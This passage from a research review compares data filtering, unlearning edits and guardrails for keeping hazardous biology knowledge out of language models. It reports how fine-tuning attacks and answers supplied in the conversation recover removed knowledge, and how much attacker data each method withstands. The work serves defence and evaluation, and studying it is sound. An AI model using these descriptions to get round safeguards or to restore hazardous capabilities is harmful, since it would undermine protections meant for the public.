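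The filtered models knew much less hazardous biology than the unfiltered one and did as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted. Earlier safeguards in the weights had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers also applied circuit breaking, an edit broadly similar to RMU, to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

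Circuit breaking did better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but O'Brien and colleagues found a flaw in WMDP that makes such scores hard to interpret: always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that knows no virology but tends to pick the longest answer would score well above the 25% expected from guessing, so an edit that lowers the score to 25% may have damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a test that doesn't show the options together, and filtering did best on it.

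Two later studies used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so that a news story with one medical sentence loses only that sentence. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents raised that fraction to about 1/30.

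They also measured how much medical text an attacker needs to bring each model up to the unfiltered model's level. The attacker needed 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Document filtering had a much larger advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, possibly because the two studies used different edits and measured recovery differently. The case for filtering is therefore strong, but its strength depends on how finely the developer filters.

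After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. This is surprising because a model that knows no medicine might have trouble recognising medical questions. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with gradient ascent, which they alternated with ordinary training from the beginning. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. Gradient ascent can therefore work well during the original training even though it fails when applied to a finished model.

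These are all small models by the standards of 2026, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training theirs once the unfiltered one reached 50% on hazardous biology. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it suits subjects a developer can name in advance, such as weapons. Someone who asks for deletion after training has to wait for the next model.

### Knowledge supplied in the conversation

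A capable model can use knowledge removed from its weights as soon as a user or a search tool supplies it in the conversation, and may infer more from it. Ilia Shumailov and co-authors named this limit "ununlearning" in 2024.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with 1,000 questions based on biology papers. When a question came with the paper's abstract, which contained the answer, the filtered models did well even though they hadn't learned the material in training. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, because it disrupts how the model processes such text from any source. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

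How much this matters depends on what the user already has. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model. The danger is greater if the model can combine several papers into something the user couldn't have worked out alone. Their test doesn't measure that because it uses only one abstract per question.

A developer can also use this limit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping hazardous knowledge in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users. The developer could then grant or withdraw access without changing the weights, much as with a guardrail, but a thief who stole only the weights wouldn't get the knowledge.

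### Which approach suits which user

The answer to whether changing the weights removes more depends on how the user reaches the model:

| Approach | Ordinary questions | Determined questioning | Possession of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Works if it recognises the topic | Depends on its quality, and the developer can repair it | No protection |
| Editing a finished model | Usually works, often with damage to related subjects | Varies widely, and many edits leak | Older edits fail quickly, while some new ones resist limited retraining |
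| Filtering the training data | Works for topics chosen in advance | Little to extract, unless the user supplies the material | The best protection so far, but not permanent |

For ordinary questions, a good guardrail is usually the better choice, mainly because it does less harm to neighbouring subjects than an edit.

The evidence doesn't support a general preference for editing the weights to withstand determined questioning. RMU holds up well on hazardous biology but also removes much of the model's knowledge of harmless biology, and questioning can recover most of what NPO and SimNPO hid. Good guardrails can do at least as well, and the strongest evidence comes from deployed classifiers like Anthropic's. An edit would still be useful as a second layer, because an attacker who got past the guardrail would face a model that answers less readily.

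If an attacker has the weights, guardrails are useless and most edits delay the attacker only briefly. The combination of CIR and MCU may be an exception, but it hasn't been tested against the range of attacks that defeated earlier methods. A developer who plans to publish a model should therefore filter its training data, and should expect that someone with enough hazardous text and computing power can still train the missing knowledge into it.
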